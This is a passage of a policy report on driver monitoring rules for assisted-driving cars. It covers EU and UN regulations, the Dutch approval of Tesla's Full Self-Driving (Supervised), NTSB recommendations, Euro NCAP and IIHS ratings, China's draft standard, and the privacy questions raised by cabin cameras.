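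The approval test is also fairly undemanding. It needs only one test driver, who by default wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. The driver looks at points such as a knee, the passenger footwell and the centre screen. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, sunglasses more than doubled the gaze error, so a system could pass the EU test and still work badly for the many drivers who wear them. The car must show a fault signal if something blocks all light from the camera, so tape over the lens should trigger the signal, but dark glasses need not.

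A separate EU rule covers drowsiness. According to Deans and colleagues, carmakers can meet it either with a camera or by analysing how the driver steers. The law therefore does not require a camera to check the driver's eyelids, even in a car that steers itself.

Countries outside the EU can now use much the same distraction rule. In March 2026, countries voted 35 to 0 for UN Regulation 183, which is based on the EU text, according to UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*. UNECE's *WP.29* (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as the expected start date for four of that session's five new regulations, probably including this one.

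### UN Regulation 171 and its amendments

Countries have been expanding UN Regulation 171, the rule for Level 2 systems, in stages.

| Version | What it allows or requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | General rules for Level 2 systems, including driver monitoring | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| First series of amendments | The car may start manoeuvres itself and skip some requests to hold the wheel | Adopted |
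| Second series of amendments | The car may start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on all roads | Adopted in June 2026, probably not yet in force |
| Supplement to the first series | The car may skip requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h | Sent for a vote in November 2026 |

UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) proposed the first series, and its *UN R171* (2026) proposed the supplement. The description of the second series comes from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road safety group that opposes that series. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) gives overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation as an example of a manoeuvre the car starts itself.

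Countries adopted the second series in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Countries have six months to object to an adopted amendment, after which the EU publishes the text in its Official Journal (European Commission, 2025). Amendments adopted in March 2026 had a provisional start date of 2 October. On the same timetable, the second series would take effect around mid-January 2027.

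The supplement was more contentious. Several countries questioned the idea of a highway-like road before UNECE's working party on automated vehicles sent the supplement for a vote, according to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. China said the idea did not fit its road classification, France said it was meant only for the second series, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be.

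When a car no longer requires the driver to hold the wheel, it relies on the camera to tell whether the driver is paying attention, so the definition of looking at the road matters more. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, lists changes to the rules on how a car judges that a driver has visually disengaged, how it escalates its warnings, and when it must prevent the driver from switching the system on.

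The original regulation also requires carmakers to design systems that discourage drivers from doing anything the law does not allow in manual driving. A system that tolerated texting in light traffic, as Elon Musk said Tesla's does in the United States, would be hard to reconcile with this rule. UNECE adds that carmakers should not advertise these systems in terms that national authorities consider misleading.

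### Should drivers be allowed to take their hands off the wheel?

One argument for allowing hands-off driving is that a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. On the Volvo test track, most of the drivers who crashed after reminders to hold the wheel were holding it. A camera at least measures where the driver is looking. A common rule also means carmakers don't have to seek a special exemption for each system. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, points out that BMW already had European approval for hands-off motorway driving, and that Ford's BlueCruise had it under Article 39, a provision of EU law for new technology that existing rules don't cover.

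But countries have seen little evidence that the change improves safety. At a UNECE session in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough before the regulation was expanded. The chair of the task force replied that each series of amendments adds new uses and is not meant to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations.

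Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring rules, but its representative said that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Under the new UN rules, a Level 2 car may behave much like a Level 3 car when it is working well, but it can still fail without warning the driver.

ETSC objects that the driver remains fully responsible while having less to do, and that a camera cannot detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. The evidence from the Volvo drivers supports this, but it also suggests that keeping hands on the wheel would not solve the problem. A clearer drawback of hands-off driving is that drivers take longer to resume steering. Hands-free Super Cruise drivers took about 0.6 seconds longer, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 20 metres, though hand position may not explain all of the difference.

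The FIA, the international motoring federation, supports automated driving but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people can mistake hands-free assistance for a self-driving system.

ETSC also wants an EU agency to investigate crashes. Its description of Europe as "driving blind" compared with the United States is somewhat overstated, because Regulation 171 requires carmakers to monitor their systems in use. The regulation's definition of a safety-critical event includes any collision in which someone needs medical help or an airbag inflates while the system is on. But carmakers report to the authorities that approved their cars, and Europe has no central body like NHTSA that collects the reports and can order a recall.

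### The Dutch approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) became the main test of these rules on 10 April 2026, when RDW approved it for the Netherlands. Tesla had to show that the system met Regulation 171 and rely on Article 39 for functions the regulation did not allow. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval involved more than 400 requirements, 1.6 million kilometres of driving on EU roads and over 4,500 track test scenarios.

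Drivers using the system in the Netherlands do not have to hold the wheel. RDW says sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. The car warns inattentive drivers and eventually locks them out of the system for a time. According to Popa, drivers must also pass a tutorial and a quiz before they first switch it on. RDW warns against applying American experience directly to European cars, because they run different software.

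Six days after the approval, ETSC published *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), requesting the evidence behind the decision. ETSC asked how the car judges that a driver's hands are available, what happens if the driver is holding a phone in one hand, and how RDW had assessed overreliance over weeks and months of use. It also noted that the system appeared to go beyond even the second series of amendments.

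RDW answered some questions after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW staff did more than 1,000 of their own test runs, spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and checked Tesla's statistical analysis. They compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

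This is a substantial investigation, but outsiders cannot check the part about driver attention. RDW gave no figures for how often the monitoring misses a distracted driver, and says that commercially sensitive information limits what it can publish. It has also softened its conclusion, from calling the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to calling it "at least as safe" by June.

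RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define a relevant incident. If it meant serious crashes, a fleet that averaged one every 8 million kilometres would still have about a 5% chance of having none in 24 million. Each car had averaged only about 600 kilometres, or perhaps ten hours of driving. In the Volvo field trial, some drivers became more distracted only after a few weeks, so an early record like this could miss drivers who later come to rely too much on the system.

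Other countries could recognise the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so, according to Popa. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, said in June that it was assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions. It recognised the approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). By then, at least seven EU countries, including the Netherlands, had approved the system or recognised the Dutch approval.

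RDW has approved Tesla's request to reduce the amount by which its software can exceed the speed limit from a maximum of 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, that lowers the top speed from 120 to 88 km/h, which gives a driver who looks up late more time to react.

Approval for the whole EU needs a majority in a committee of member states. The committee may vote on 15 December 2026 on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Germany's transport minister supports approval, according to AUTO BILD's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*. ETSC objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on one national approval.

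### The United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates if something later seems wrong. It can press for a recall, as it did with Autopilot in 2023, but it has no fixed standard for judging driver monitoring systems. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress told the Department of Transportation to research driver monitoring and consider whether to require it. The department had already helped pay for the Iowa simulator study of attention alerts.

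The NTSB can recommend rules but cannot make them. After the two fatal Mach-E crashes, letters from the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car capable of Level 2 driving. The systems would have to do at least three things:

- warn drivers who accumulate many short glances away from the road
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at something in front of it, such as a phone
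- give alerts through more than one sense, early and often enough to keep the driver's eyes off the road as little as possible

The first would address the San Antonio driver's repeated looks at the centre screen, and the second would address the phone in Philadelphia. The EU's rules for distraction warnings require neither. Neither Regulation 171 nor the NTSB specifies a limit for repeated short glances, so NHTSA would still have to set one.

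This is more direct than the NTSB's approach in 2020, when it wanted NHTSA to develop performance standards with SAE International before requiring them. The NTSB has now closed those recommendations, classing NHTSA's response as acceptable. It classed the response to its 2017 requests for better crash data as unacceptable. In place of those requests, it wants cars to notify their makers of serious crashes automatically and to record whether the automation was on, which alerts the driver received and whether the monitoring had a fault. The new recommendations do not repeat the 2017 request for mileage with the automation on, so better crash records still won't be enough to calculate a crash rate.

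The NTSB asked Ford to make the same three improvements to monitoring in its new vehicles. It also wants BlueCruise to run only when automatic emergency braking is on, and to limit speeding more tightly. None of these recommendations would change the cars Ford has already sold. Reuters reporter Shepardson quotes Ford as saying it will take them "under serious consideration". NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

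Another letter to the Department of Transportation asks for design guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle. If such guidelines had limited the Mach-E's hands-free mode to speeds at which its cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, the San Antonio driver could not have used it at 74 mph.

In March 2026, NHTSA said publicly that it would review the recommendations and had three investigations into BlueCruise pending. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi put further pressure on the agency in September with a letter about sleeping Tesla drivers, in which he asked for answers by the end of the month. A letter from a single congressman cannot compel NHTSA to write a standard.

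### Safety ratings from Euro NCAP and IIHS

Ratings can push carmakers further than the law does, because buyers can compare them. Euro NCAP assesses monitoring in all the cars it rates, whether or not they can steer themselves. Its testers act out long and repeated looks away from the road. Carmakers must also show how their systems cope with different faces, eyewear and lighting, which the EU test largely leaves out because it uses a single driver. Deans and colleagues report that carmakers and their suppliers now design their systems around both the EU rules and Euro NCAP.

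Driver monitoring is only one part of a Euro NCAP star rating, which also covers areas such as how well the car protects people in a crash. Five stars therefore do not guarantee excellent monitoring, and a buyer who cares about monitoring has to check the detailed scores.

IIHS rates partial automation separately. To earn the top grade, a car has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and slow down if the driver never responds. IIHS also checks that the automation will not run with the seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking off, which is close to what the NTSB now wants from Ford.

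In its first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one, on the Lexus LS, acceptable. None was rated good. BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems were rated poor. These ratings are a weak guide to cars on sale in late 2026 because they apply to older models and software, and Tesla, for example, has since changed its monitoring. They do show that having a camera was not enough for a good rating, since BlueCruise already had one and was rated poor.

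IIHS wants the driver to start or confirm a lane change, so that the driver stays involved, but the second series of amendments to UN Regulation 171 now lets the car start overtaking without confirmation. A carmaker that offers this feature in Europe might have to turn it off in the United States to score well.

### China's planned standard

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft compulsory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2 systems. China's representative told the UNECE session in January 2026 that China was following Regulation 171 closely while developing the standard. China's questions about safety evidence and its objection to highway-like roads suggest that it will not simply copy the UN rules. Carmakers selling the same model in China and Europe may therefore need two versions of the monitoring software.

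### Fixed rules or freedom for carmakers?

A fixed rule, such as the EU's set gaze area and time limits for distraction warnings, is easy to check and gives every driver the same minimum. But a carmaker can comply with a fixed rule and still miss its purpose. For example, the EU timer only has to ignore interruptions shorter than a tolerance the carmaker chooses, which can be as little as 0.05 seconds. With a tolerance that short, a driver could reset the timer by glancing at the road too briefly to take anything in.

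Regulation 171 leaves more to the carmaker. UNECE words its requirements as things a system "shall", "shall aim to" or "shall be designed to" do. Authorities check the last kind mainly by examining the design. This lets carmakers use better methods, such as a limit that tightens at high speed, and avoids writing today's camera technology into law. It also makes the result depend on how well one national authority examines documents that the public may never see.

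The NTSB's recommendations fall between these approaches. They list the lapses that a system must detect and let the carmaker decide how to detect them. This would suit a field where nobody has established how long a driver can safely look away, but only if testers have real drivers, including people who wear glasses, act out the lapses and then publish how many the car misses. Without published results, carmakers would have little reason to do more than the minimum needed to pass.

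### Privacy in the cabin

A camera used to detect distraction could also record who is in the car and what they do. The EU's distraction rule therefore forbids the warning system from identifying anyone by their face or other biometric data. The system may use camera images, but it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work, within a closed loop. EU data protection law also applies.

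These limits cover the distraction warning, but not every use of a cabin camera. Biometric Update's *New EU vehicle safety rules create tailwind for biometric driver monitoring* describes a Spanish company, Mettis AI, that uses facial recognition to link driving behaviour to the right driver in a fleet. An employer may have a fair reason to know which driver keeps falling asleep, but a driver whose job depends on the recordings is less able to refuse them than someone who buys a car.

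Protecting drivers' privacy makes monitoring somewhat less accurate. A car can assess a driver better if it stores that person's normal pattern of looking and blinking. A system that is not allowed to identify the driver has to learn the pattern again on each trip or rely on an average that fits some people poorly.

Crash investigation creates a sharper conflict because investigators may need images of the driver. The NTSB could tell that the Philadelphia driver was probably holding a phone only because the Ford had saved a picture of her. A carmaker would find it hard to argue that a distraction warning needs to keep such a picture to work. The NTSB's proposed list of crash data avoids most of this problem because it covers alerts and system faults, not images. The data on that list would have shown the alert she received, but not the object in her hand.

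A car could keep the last half-minute of gaze data in temporary memory, overwrite it continuously and save it only after a crash. That would have covered both of the San Antonio driver's alerts and where he looked between them. Carmakers would not need to collect any data from ordinary journeys. Lawmakers would still have to decide who may read the data after a crash, because it could help convict the driver.
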